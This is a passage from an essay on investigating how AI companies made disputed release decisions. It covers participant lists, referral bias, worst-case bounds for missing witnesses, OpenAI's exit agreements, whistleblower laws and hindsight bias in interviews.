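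Message channels often include people who never attended a meeting, such as a tester who posted an odd result and received no reply. Investigators need to know who belonged to the channel on the dates in question, because a membership list exported a year later may omit people whose accounts the company has since closed.

Outsiders can find participants' names in the acknowledgements of research papers and the credits of system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks. But the company decides whom to credit. Someone who left before publication, or who asked the company to remove their name, may appear only in an earlier draft. Outsiders' other sources are mostly court exhibits, open letters and former staff, so their lists will probably be too short.

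It also helps to list separately anyone the company arguably should have consulted but didn't. For the launch of ChatGPT, that would include OpenAI's board.

Each entry needs the person's role in the decision, their position at the time, where they are now and whether the investigators reached them. The position at the time matters because today's head of safety may have been a junior tester then, with no power to stop anything. The invented entries below show one way to set this out.

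| Role in the decision | Position at the time | Now | Source of the name | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran tests for deception | Outside contractor | Works for a rival developer | Message channel | Refused |
| Signed off the launch | Product lead | Same post | Approval log | Interviewed |
| Advised a delay | Policy adviser | Left the company | Another witness | No reply after one reminder |
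| Reviewed the test results | Safety researcher | Heads a safety team | Meeting invitation | On leave; not yet asked |

### Why referrals favour one side

Besides checking records, investigators usually ask each witness who else they should talk to, a method called snowball sampling. It can turn up participants who appear in no document, and people are more willing to talk when someone they trust has introduced them. But witnesses tend to know, like and have current contact details for people who saw things their way. Even without meaning to hide anyone, a launch lead will name colleagues who helped with the launch, and a safety researcher who resigned will name others who resigned.

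Kirchherr and Charles (2018), in *Enhancing the sample diversity of snowball samples*, measured this lean in disputes over large dams in Southeast Asia, where the camps were similarly hostile. Campaigners and academics mostly opposed the companies, governments and international donors that wanted to build. One researcher had a private-sector background, and 47% of the interviews that began with that researcher's contacts were with private companies. Another was closest to local campaign groups, which supplied 57% of the interviews that began with that researcher's contacts. Interviews that began with an unsolicited call or email showed no marked lean.

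Both researchers' chains still reached nearly every kind of participant, so snowball sampling can reach people on the other side. More rounds of referrals didn't help much, however. About a fifth of the interviews came from the third round or later, and none of those was with a dam developer, the group the researchers had expected to be hardest to reach. This evidence comes from a single project, which Kirchherr and Charles reconstructed afterwards from 211 contact attempts and 81 interviews.

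Starting with several people only partly solves the problem. In *Measuring transnational social fields through binational link-tracing sampling*, a study with nine starting contacts, referrals clustered by sex and by place of residence. About 61% of the resulting network traced back to a single starting contact, and two of the nine led to no further participants. An inquiry that begins with nine carefully varied witnesses could likewise end up hearing mostly from people connected to just one of them.

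The participant list is a better remedy because it includes people nobody recommended, but approaching them without an introduction is slow. In the dam study, 25% of cold approaches led to an interview, compared with 62% of referrals. The true figure for cold approaches may be lower, because the researchers may have lost track of some failures. Sending a single reminder to 28 people led to ten more interviews, while sending three reminders to each of seven others led to none.

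Snowballing can also mislead investigators about when to stop. Interviewers often stop at saturation, the point at which further interviews add nothing new. Members of one faction will repeat one another fairly soon, so investigators who interview only that faction will think they have finished. Bleich and Pekkanen therefore look for saturation across networks as well as within them. They also suggest reporting it question by question, because witnesses may agree on what happened while interviews are still producing new explanations of why.

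### The size of the possible error

In an invented example, 40 people took part in a decision to release a model. Of these, 30 still work at the company and 10 have left. An internal review interviews 25 of those who stayed and none of those who left. Three of the 25 say they objected, so the review reports that 12% of its witnesses objected.

How far could that 12% be from the figure for all forty? Survey researchers face the same problem when people don't answer, and Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, give the formula:

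error of the average among those heard = share not heard × (average among the heard − average among the not heard)

For a yes-or-no question, the average is the share who answer yes. The formula works because the true average combines the averages of the two groups, weighted by size. Here the review missed 15 of the 40 people (37.5%). If nine of those 15 (60%) had objected, the error would be 0.375 × (12% − 60%) = −18 percentage points, and the true share would be 30%.

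The error is large only when many people don't answer and they differ a lot from those who do. Groves and Couper illustrate this with a survey of spending on clothes, in which the people who answer spend an average of $201 a quarter. If 40% of people don't answer and they spend an average of $228, the survey's average is $10.80 too low. If 5% don't answer and they spend $501, it is $15 too low. If 40% don't answer and they spend $501, it is $120 too low, which is more than a third of the true average.

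A review that heard from 95% of participants can report averages fairly safely, but one that heard from 60% isn't necessarily wrong. Researchers often treat the response rate as a measure of how representative a survey is. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) explains that a falling rate raises the potential for bias, but whether there is any depends on how much the missing people differ from those who responded. After a bitter dispute over a release, they may differ a lot, because some of them may have left over the dispute.

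If the witnesses are truthful, a bare count of objectors, such as "three people objected", is a minimum, because people the review missed could raise the number but not lower it.

### Worst-case bounds

The formula is hard to use because it requires the average among people nobody heard from. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes a way to avoid guessing that average, which Manski began to develop in 1989. The investigator assumes nothing about the missing answers and works out the lowest and highest results they allow.

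In the invented case, 3 of the 40 people (7.5%) objected if none of the 15 missing people did, and 18 of the 40 (45%) objected if all of them did. That range is 37.5 points wide, and for a yes-or-no question the width always equals the share of people missing from the review. A company ten times the size would get an equally wide range if its review missed the same share.

Some statisticians have found such ranges too wide to be useful. Manski recounts that William Cochran, who had proposed a related worst-case method for surveys with two colleagues in 1954, later dismissed its results as too large. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also says that Cochran abandoned the idea because it often gave very conservative results. The complaint is fair for the range of 7.5% to 45%, which could mean a few isolated doubters or nearly half of those involved.

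Researchers usually get a single number by assuming that answers are "missing at random", meaning that whether an answer is missing has nothing to do with what it would have been. Manski thinks this is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. In the invented case, it would mean that those who quit had objected no more often than those who stayed. A reviewer who reports 12% for everyone is making that assumption, probably without noticing. Reporting the wide range would at least make it obvious that someone should find the ten who left.

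Suppose the review does so and hears from six of them, five of whom say they objected. That brings the total to 31 people heard, eight of whom objected, with nine still missing. The possible range becomes 8 to 17 out of 40, or 20% to 42.5%. The range is still wide, but its lowest value is well above the 12% that the review first reported, so six interviews were enough to rule that figure out. Groves and Couper found something similar in their clothing examples. They calculated that to detect the error, a follow-up survey would need to reach seven non-respondents in the worst case and more than 20,000 in the mildest.

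### A best estimate, and what could move it

Dividing 8 by 31 gives about 26%, but this still underweights the staff who left, because the review heard from only three in five of them, compared with five in six of those who stayed. Survey researchers correct for this by weighting each group by its real size. Here, 12% of the thirty who stayed is 3.6 people, and five-sixths of the ten who left is about 8.3, for a total of 11.9 out of 40, or about 30%.

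Weighting still assumes that responses are missing at random, but only within each group. It treats the four departed staff whom the review still hasn't heard from as if they resembled the six it has. They may not, because people who are willing to talk after leaving may be those with the most to complain about. There could be anywhere from five to nine objectors among the departed staff. With the estimate for the remaining staff kept at 3.6, the overall figure is between 21.5% and 31.5%. The estimate of 30% is close to the top of that range, so the four missing people could lower it much more than they could raise it. A review that publishes "about 30%" should also publish this range.

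Knowing why people are missing can also narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applied worst-case ranges to HIV rates in Malawi, where some people's status was missing because of careless data collection or because they had moved away. It narrowed the range by assuming that these reasons were unrelated to whether a person had HIV. In the invented review, two of the five remaining missing staff might have been on parental leave. If the investigators assume that these two objected at the same 12% rate as their colleagues, the range shrinks from 20%–42.5% to about 21%–38%. They could not reasonably make that assumption about people who resigned.

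All these ranges assume the answers are true. If some of the 22 remaining staff who said they hadn't objected had in fact objected but were afraid to admit it, the real share could be higher than the top of the range.

### The limits of counting

If the review eventually hears 39 of the forty, the possible range is only 2.5 points wide. The review could still get the decision badly wrong if the fortieth person was the only other person present when an executive turned down a request for more time.

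Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo (2024), in *Aligning Interviewing with Process Tracing*, discuss this problem for research that reconstructs, step by step, how an outcome came about. They argue that the relevance of witnesses matters more than their number, because often only a few people can supply the evidence for a step. They question the assumption behind one sociology journal's warning that it would look carefully at papers based solely on interviews with fewer than 35 people. They do not think a study with 600 interviews automatically carries more weight than one with 35.

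Investigators can allow for this by keeping a second list of the main steps in the decision and who was present at each. The list shows which steps had only one witness or none. In the Hugging Face case, one such step would be the 27 June advice that there was no need to stop the test. Perhaps only a handful of people know whether anyone argued against that advice, and interviewing others could not replace their accounts.

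The percentages also depend on who is on the list. If twelve of forty participants objected, the share is 30%. If the company adds twenty people who were only copied in on emails, and none of them objected, the share drops to 20%. Counting only the safety team can inflate the share instead. The definition of "took part" therefore needs to be written down before anyone knows the answers.

Objectors can be wrong even when they make up a large share of the participants. By Taylor's count, over 95% of OpenAI's employees asked for Altman's return in 2023, but that doesn't prove the directors had no good grounds to dismiss him. If 30% of participants objected to a release, doubt was widespread, and an account of the release should mention it. Whether the doubt was justified depends on the reasons people gave and on what the tests had found by then, so one tester who had seen the model fail may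 have had a better case than 39 colleagues who hadn't.

### What a published account should disclose

Authors seldom publish enough for readers to do these calculations. In *Elite Interviewing in Political Science*, Tuncel examined 145 articles, published in 13 leading journals between 2000 and 2023, that used interviews with politicians, officials and other influential people. About 26% did not give the number of interviewees, about 71% did not discuss how they were recruited, and 82% did not list them, even by occupation. Articles with an online appendix disclosed more. There is little reason to expect a company's post-mortem to disclose more than peer-reviewed research does.

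Bleich and Pekkanen's standard adapts easily to accounts of AI decisions. Readers need:

- how the investigators built the list of participants, and who supplied the names
- how many people were on it, by broad role and by whether they have since left
- how many in each group gave an interview, refused or never answered, and how many the investigators didn't approach
- how many witnesses came through other witnesses
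- for each important claim, how many people the investigators asked about it and how many agreed
- any finding that rests on one or two witnesses, and why the investigators believed them

The fifth item is easy to overlook. "Three witnesses objected" could mean three of all 25 witnesses or three of only four, depending on how many the interviewers asked. On the last item, Bleich and Pekkanen suggest that a witness may deserve more trust when they speak against their own interests.

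Confidentiality limits how much of this an author can safely print. In the invented case, reporting that five of the six departed witnesses objected might let former colleagues guess who the sixth was. Bleich and Pekkanen's model table names a politician who refused an interview, but in a study of a company, naming the people who refused could expose the ones who talked. Authors can merge small groups and say that they did. Overall totals will rarely put anyone at risk.

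The New Yorker's investigation of Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, falls short of this standard, at least as Farrow presented it. He wrote that they had interviewed "more than 100 people" and obtained over 200 pages of documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026). The figure, as reported there, doesn't include how many people refused or how many interviewees were current staff, former staff or outsiders. Because it covers the whole investigation, it also doesn't show how many witnesses had first-hand knowledge of any particular decision.

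The New Yorker's investigation of Sam Altman clearly included dissenters who had left. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the story drew on memos by staff including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both later left to found AI companies. A sceptical reader would also want to know how many people who had worked closely with Altman and trusted him agreed to talk. Farrow and Marantz included Altman's responses to individual allegations, but a short note on how many people from each side talked would also have helped, and it need not have exposed a source.

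Wijk and colleagues did better on the Hugging Face attack because their report opens with its dates, the time they spent on site and the redaction statement. However, the opening has no similar statement about witnesses. That omission hardly affects their conclusions about the agents, which rest mainly on the transcripts, but an inquiry into the staff's own decisions would need such a statement.

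The Decoder reports that the access METR wants for a thorough inquiry includes interviewing staff. Investigators with that access could adapt the redaction statement to say that, except where noted, they heard everyone whose evidence was important to their conclusions. They could honestly write that only if they had listed who took part in the decision.

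## Why departed and dissenting staff stay silent, and how to reach them

Investigators can write to everyone on their list of participants, but some will refuse to talk and others will never reply. Their reasons matter because different reasons remove different kinds of evidence. A confidentiality agreement stops people from revealing what they learned at work, whether it reflects well or badly on the company, while a non-disparagement agreement stops them only from criticising the company. If ten people sign a non-disparagement agreement on leaving after a disputed release, those who thought the release was right can say so and the others can't, so an author who relies on their public statements will think nobody objected.

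### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, according to the passage Willison (2024) quoted.

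Piper published the documents within a week. Employees promised to make no "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to "any third party" in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. That wording covers historians and outside investigators as well as reporters. Anyone who broke the promise was liable, without limit, for all the damage OpenAI might suffer. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong forum post that reproduces these clauses, interpreted another of them as forbidding anything that might make OpenAI less valuable. Jacob Hilton objected that this clause was only meant to stop people from taking OpenAI's business relationships, and the post added a note that he might be right.

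The equity was often worth millions of dollars. OpenAI was a private company, so staff could sell their units only when it arranged a sale, known as a tender offer. In a separation letter, OpenAI told departing staff to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. In at least two cases, the paperwork expired after only seven days. When employees asked for more time to find a lawyer, OpenAI's representatives replied that not signing could affect their equity. One man who refused to sign and hired a lawyer then received a warning that he would be unable to take part in future tender offers. He would still own his units but might be unable to sell them for as long as OpenAI stayed private.

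Most departing staff signed the exit agreement, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, refused. Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at stake at about $2 million, which he estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining still barred him from revealing what he had seen there. Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger were also not bound by the exit agreement, though OpenAI may never have offered it to some of them.

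*OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces Altman's response of 18 May, in which he wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed the separation letter, and in April 2023 Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation papers, which allowed the company to cancel a dismissed employee's vested equity at its sole discretion. Executives do sign long documents without reading every clause, so the signatures don't prove that either man was lying, but they do show that the threat came from the company's own governing documents rather than from one overzealous administrator.

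OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's equity. That may well be true, but it is weak evidence of how many people kept quiet, because if the threat of cancellation worked, OpenAI would not have had to carry it out.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement clauses and said it would drop them from its standard exit papers, NBC Los Angeles reported. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. Those still bound are probably more senior than average, because a departing employee needs bargaining power to get a mutual promise,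 and some may have been present for important decisions.

### What changed after the releases

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 people might have signed a non-disparagement agreement, and found only five who had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them from it. Both figures are rough. The larger one comes from an incomplete list of former staff, and several people the authors named said they had never signed. The authors asked everyone who was free of the agreement to say so, so that the others' silence would be more noticeable. They took the idea from "warrant canaries", statements on a company's website that it has never received a secret order to hand over customers' data. If an order arrives, the company can remove the statement without mentioning the order.

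The replies showed how hard silence is to interpret. OpenAI emailed one former employee to lift the ban on criticism, but that person still had to keep the agreement's existence secret and so could not announce the release. The former employee asked OpenAI for permission and got it, but suspected that others had kept quiet. The emails also differed. In one, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", while in another it lifted only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses. Beth Barnes, then head of research at METR, pointed out that her original agreement required both parties to sign any change, so she did not know what legal force OpenAI's email had.

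Barnes also wrote that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions, and that she had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. In her experience, three other things discouraged criticism more. Confidentiality agreements covered anything a person had observed inside a company. Companies could retaliate informally, for example by collaborating less or making life harder for a critic's former colleagues. And many researchers wanted to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

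This is one person's view, and Barnes's work depended on the companies' cooperation more than most former employees' work does. If she is right, lifting a non-disparagement clause removes one of the smaller obstacles, because an investigator learns little from a witness who can call a release reckless but can't describe the test results that made it so.

Much less is public about other companies' agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had never tied non-disparagement promises to vested equity but had included them by default in severance agreements. He said that Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at Google DeepMind after leaving OpenAI, described his agreement with Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, as far more normal.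 He said it had a time-limited non-solicitation clause, which usually stops people from recruiting former colleagues. His contract is weak evidence of what Alphabet asks of other employees.

### Shares that staff can't sell yet

Equity can discourage criticism even when no contract mentions it, because a shareholder who damages the company's reputation also loses money. Some shareholders speak out anyway. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, describes Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months. He had about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until some time after the company's stock market listing. The morning after he announced his departure, he wrote publicly that the leading AI companies were overvalued and advised former colleagues who were eligible to sell their shares to do so.

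Ho was arguing against his own financial interest, which makes him more believable. But he had just founded a company to sell training data to AI developers, and his argument that future progress depends on tasks that are hard to check is good for that business. He criticised the price of the shares and didn't describe a disputed launch or a failed test, so his case doesn't show that a former colleague could speak as freely about those.

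People who stay may have far more money at stake than those who leave. Greg Brockman testified in May 2026 that his share of OpenAI was worth more than $20 billion and perhaps as much as $30 billion, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. Unlike a nervous former employee, he can speak with the company's approval, but he has a very large financial reason to defend its past decisions. Investigators who ask departed staff about their shares should ask current staff too. Otherwise the published account will disclose only the critics' interests.

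### Fear, rivals, lawsuits and loyalty

Fear of dismissal mostly silences people who still work at the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says he refused to sign the staff letter demanding the board's resignation and wrote a memo criticising the company's cybersecurity. He says he sent the memo to the board after a serious security incident, and that OpenAI reprimanded him for this and later dismissed him for leaking information that was not confidential. *OpenAI #8*, which summarises his account, warns that it is only his side of the story, although OpenAI had not responded after more than a week. Colleagues who believed his account would have had a reason not to take their own objections to the board.

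If current staff are afraid to speak and former staff are not, nearly all the criticism in an account will come from people who left. Readers may then attribute it to resentment, even when people who stayed had raised the same objections in private.

The dismissals of Balesni, Korbak and Wang in 2026 suggest that the pressure to stay silent now comes more from confidentiality rules than from exit agreements. The three publicly disputed OpenAI's accusations within days. Under the exit terms of early 2024, doing so could have put their equity at risk. Current staff who want to talk to an outside investigator may still worry that the company will treat the conversation as a breach of confidentiality.

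Some former staff keep quiet to protect their careers. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* named several people who had moved from OpenAI to government institutes or groups that evaluate AI, including Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute. It raised the question of how anyone could evaluate a company they had promised not to criticise. One person replied that people in such posts avoid publicly criticising companies anyway, so as not to look partisan, so the agreement might make little difference. That seems likely for public statements. The argument is weaker for confidential interviews, where criticism might breach a lifelong contract even though it would not endanger a reputation for neutrality.

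Working for a rival can discourage former staff from talking or make them more willing to. The new employer may tell recruits not to discuss their old job in case the former employer sues over trade secrets. Others speak freely, and their criticism helps the company they now work for. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and later co-founded Anthropic. According to Nolan (2025), in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* reports that they described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Both had been senior at OpenAI, so an interviewer could usefully ask what they argued for at the time and whether any record shows it.

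The "OpenAI Files", which Nolan covers, is a collection of concerns about OpenAI published in June 2025 by two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project. They drew on lawsuits, social media posts, press reports and open letters, and much of the material was already public. Such a collection is a good place to find names, but it can include only people who have already spoken or whose words someone has reported. The same critic may also appear in a lawsuit, a newspaper and an open letter, and so be mistaken for three witnesses.

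Lawyers usually advise anyone involved in a live case not to discuss it, so both camps stay quiet until a trial forces some of them to answer questions, and then only those that lawyers ask and the judge allows. During Musk's suit, OpenAI's lawyers made public a message in which Musk warned Brockman that he and Altman would become "the most hated men in America", but the judge did not let the jury hear about it. The same trial put testimony from Murati, Toner and McCauley on the public record, so an author who can wait for a case to end may learn more than the witnesses would have volunteered.

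Loyalty to former colleagues is harder to detect because a loyal witness may agree to an interview but leave out one person's name, blaming "the process" for a particular manager's decision. People who resigned together may protect one another just as much, for example by not mentioning that one of them originally supported the release.

Some people stay silent because they have no objection or have never thought about the issue. Ho suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on the company's valuation because they were busy with their work.

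### The companies' reasons for secrecy

A company may fairly redact trade secrets, security holes and personal details from a report, and the same concerns are reasons to limit what witnesses can say. A witness who described a way around a model's safeguards might harm users, and one who revealed why a colleague took medical leave might harm someone who had no part in the dispute. Bloomberg noted that nondisclosure terms are standard at many technology companies. Some OpenAI employees objected specifically to the link between a ban on criticism and their shares.

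Confidentiality can also help later investigators. Barnes wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that companies would trust her with confidential information. And if employees expect their messages to become public, they may stop putting objections in writing, which would leave investigators with fewer records.

These reasons justify protecting particular facts, but not a general ban on criticism, which also covers opinions that reveal none of those facts. A company might defend such a ban as part of a settlement to end a quarrel, which is often reasonable when the quarrel is private. But when one side knows why the company overruled its safety staff, people outside the settlement need that evidence too.

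### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, some current OpenAI staff anonymously endorsed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo and the other signatories, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. They thought ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They wanted companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously and without reprisal, and to support "a culture of open criticism" as long as trade secrets stayed protected.

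The signatories gave few examples. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the press coverage, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its search engine Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. The confidentiality agreements that staff had signed may be one reason for the lack of detail. Dissenters in that position can't give the details, and readers then discount what they say because it is vague.

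Kokotajlo was able to be more precise about things that weren't secret. In August 2024 he estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). If he is roughly right, an inquiry that started that autumn and interviewed only current employees would have missed about half of the people most likely to have objected on safety grounds.

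### Whom the whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids companies to use contracts or policies to stop certain disclosures and requires them to tell employees about their rights, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The statute's text on FindLaw lists who may receive a disclosure: the state attorney general, a federal authority, one of the employee's managers, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, historians, or a law firm or research group that the company hires to investigate.

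Legal protection also depends on who speaks and what they report. SB 53 protects any employee who reports a breach of it. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law are protected only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear exactly who belongs to that group. The risk must also pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, so a tester who objected that a chatbot flattered its users would probably not be protected. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the protections are inadequate as written, but that a generous interpretation by the state could make them much more useful.

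The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would explicitly cover former employees and contractors. It would protect reports to Congress, the Justice Department and the whistleblower's own managers, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced the bill in May 2025, argued that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage disclosures, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported that he tried to fast-track the bill in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November.

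The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of that Act, also protects some public statements. Workers can go public if they have already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. These conditions could cover an urgent warning to a journalist, but probably not an interview with a historian three years later about a danger that has passed.

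| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU directive with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, November 2026 | In force | Pending | In force |
| People | Employees, with a narrower group for risks that break no law | Current and former employees, contractors | Current and former workers, contractors |
| Subject | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a specific danger | Breaches of the AI Act |
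| Regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Journalist | No | No | Only under the conditions for going public |
| Historian or private reviewer | No | No | Rarely |

Congress could also change California's protections for staff. A House draft of June 2026 combined whistleblower protections with a three-year override of state laws on AI development, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Its authors later split it into several bills, and Saxena reported that one of them, the FRONTIER Act, would bring California's frontier safety law under federal control. It isn't clear whether the state's protections for staff would survive.

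These laws exist to get warnings to someone who can act on them, and they may do that well. They offer almost no protection to a person who helps reconstruct an old decision, so that person needs the company's permission instead.

### Releases, lawyers and confidential channels

A company that wants a full account can give witnesses written permission to talk. The problems with OpenAI's emails of 2024 suggest what such a release should do:

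- name every agreement it covers, and allow the witness to reveal that those agreements exist
- lift confidentiality for the events under review, and list the specific matters that remain secret
- promise that talking will not affect vested shares or the right to sell them in a tender offer
- meet the original contract's rules for changes, including signatures from both sides if it requires them
- cover publication of what the witness says as well as the interview

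The company should send the release to everyone on the list of participants, because people who have to ask for it identify themselves as likely critics. Investigators should also ask the company for its standard exit papers, since a witness under a secret agreement can't explain why they won't talk.

Even a witness who has a release may need a lawyer to explain what it allows. Barnes learned only later, from legal advice, that her agreement was probably unenforceable. A contributor to *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* pointed out that the US labour board had also restricted non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. Few engineers would know that, and seven days is little time to find out. In 2024 *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* asked for volunteers licensed to practise in the relevant states. An inquiry could instead pay for a few hours with a lawyer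 whom the witness chooses. The company's lawyers can't give this advice because they represent the company, and investigators shouldn't give it because they want the witness to talk.

Some people will talk only if nobody can identify them. Investigators can offer a channel outside the company's systems, but they have to explain that a court might order them to hand over their notes, and that a detail only one person knew can identify that person even without a name. Anonymity also affects what people say, which the interviewer has to account for. Barnes supported the idea of companies marking certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development at a given level of capability, so that employees can anonymously attach corrections for everyone to see. An author could similarly send a draft timeline to all participants and invite anonymous corrections.

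California's law may also help investigators learn about objections from people who never come forward. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that developers must let certain employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, give those who report monthly updates, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. Since 2026, some objections should therefore have left a dated record that includes the company's reply. An investigator can ask for that record without knowing who made the report.

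Some witnesses will still decline, and the published account should say how many and give their reasons, without guessing at motives. An author might write that of eight departed staff, three gave interviews, two said an agreement prevented them, one had a lawsuit pending, and two never replied. The author should first ask each person for permission to publish their reason. If the company refused to release staff from their agreements, the author should report that next to the number who declined, along with any reason the company gave.

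## Interviewing: timing, memory and who asks the questions

A witness who is free to talk can still give a misleading account without lying. By the interview, they know how the release turned out, have probably told the story several times, and are deciding how much to trust the interviewer. Psychologists and management researchers have measured some of these effects, mostly by comparing what people say after an event with what they or others said before it.

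### What people think they knew

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the standard experiments on hindsight bias in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of that paper, describes three of them, all with students in Israel. In the first, 367 students read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. The others also read a final sentence giving an outcome, which was false in most cases. Everyone then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been, given the information in the passage.

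On average, students who did not know the result gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57%. Reading that the Gurkhas won raised the average estimate of the Gurkhas' chance from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and the reported outcome seemed more likely in every one, by an average of about 11 percentage points. The effect varied from person to person. Just over 70% of the students who had read an outcome gave it a higher chance than the average given by those who hadn't.

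The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. One sentence in the passage said that British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. In one set of students, those who knew no outcome rated its relevance at 4.3 on a seven-point scale, those who thought the British had won rated it 5.8, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. This effect may damage a post-mortem more than the change in probabilities. A witness who believes that one odd test result predicted a failure will describe it at length, and may leave out five others that looked just as odd that week.

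Learning from an outcome isn't always a mistake, since news of a Gurkha victory tells a reader something about mountain warfare. In the second experiment, Fischhoff therefore told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still rated the reported outcome about 9 points higher than students who hadn't been told. In the third, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who didn't know the outcome. Those who had read an outcome again gave it about 9 points more than those who hadn't.

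An investigator who asks whether OpenAI's on-call staff should have seen the danger in the alert of 27 June faces the same task as that last group. Promising to ignore the outcome will probably not be enough. A better check, modelled on Fischhoff's uninformed group, would be to mix the alert with others from the same month and show them all to engineers elsewhere who don't know which one mattered.

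A further study, which Fischhoff ran with Ruth Beyth and summarised in the same paper, is the closest to an interview. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chance of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their own estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not. An interviewer could repeat the study with the OpenAI staff who bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, by asking them to recall their bets before anyone looks them up.

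Later attempts to repeat the second experiment produced different results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people and found a clear effect, with an average gap of 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the gap was only 0.12 standard deviations.

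FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online atlas of replications, lists a second failed replication, by Pinto in 2024. Like Seda and colleagues, Pinto studied depressive symptoms, and the two describe their main result in almost the same sentence, so both failures may come from the same data.

These replications asked people to imagine not knowing the outcome of a neutral event. They did not test whether people remember their own predictions about something they cared about, which is what an interviewer needs to know. In 2026, Hartmut Blank and colleagues came closer to real work by studying 351 researchers presenting conference posters. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports that researchers who had preregistered their plans found their results about as expected as those who hadn't. Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how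 general hindsight bias is. But they relied on what researchers said afterwards, so they can't show that anyone remembered their earlier expectations correctly.

An interviewer should therefore expect hindsight bias in many witnesses, but has no way to correct for it by a fixed amount.

### Judging a decision by its result

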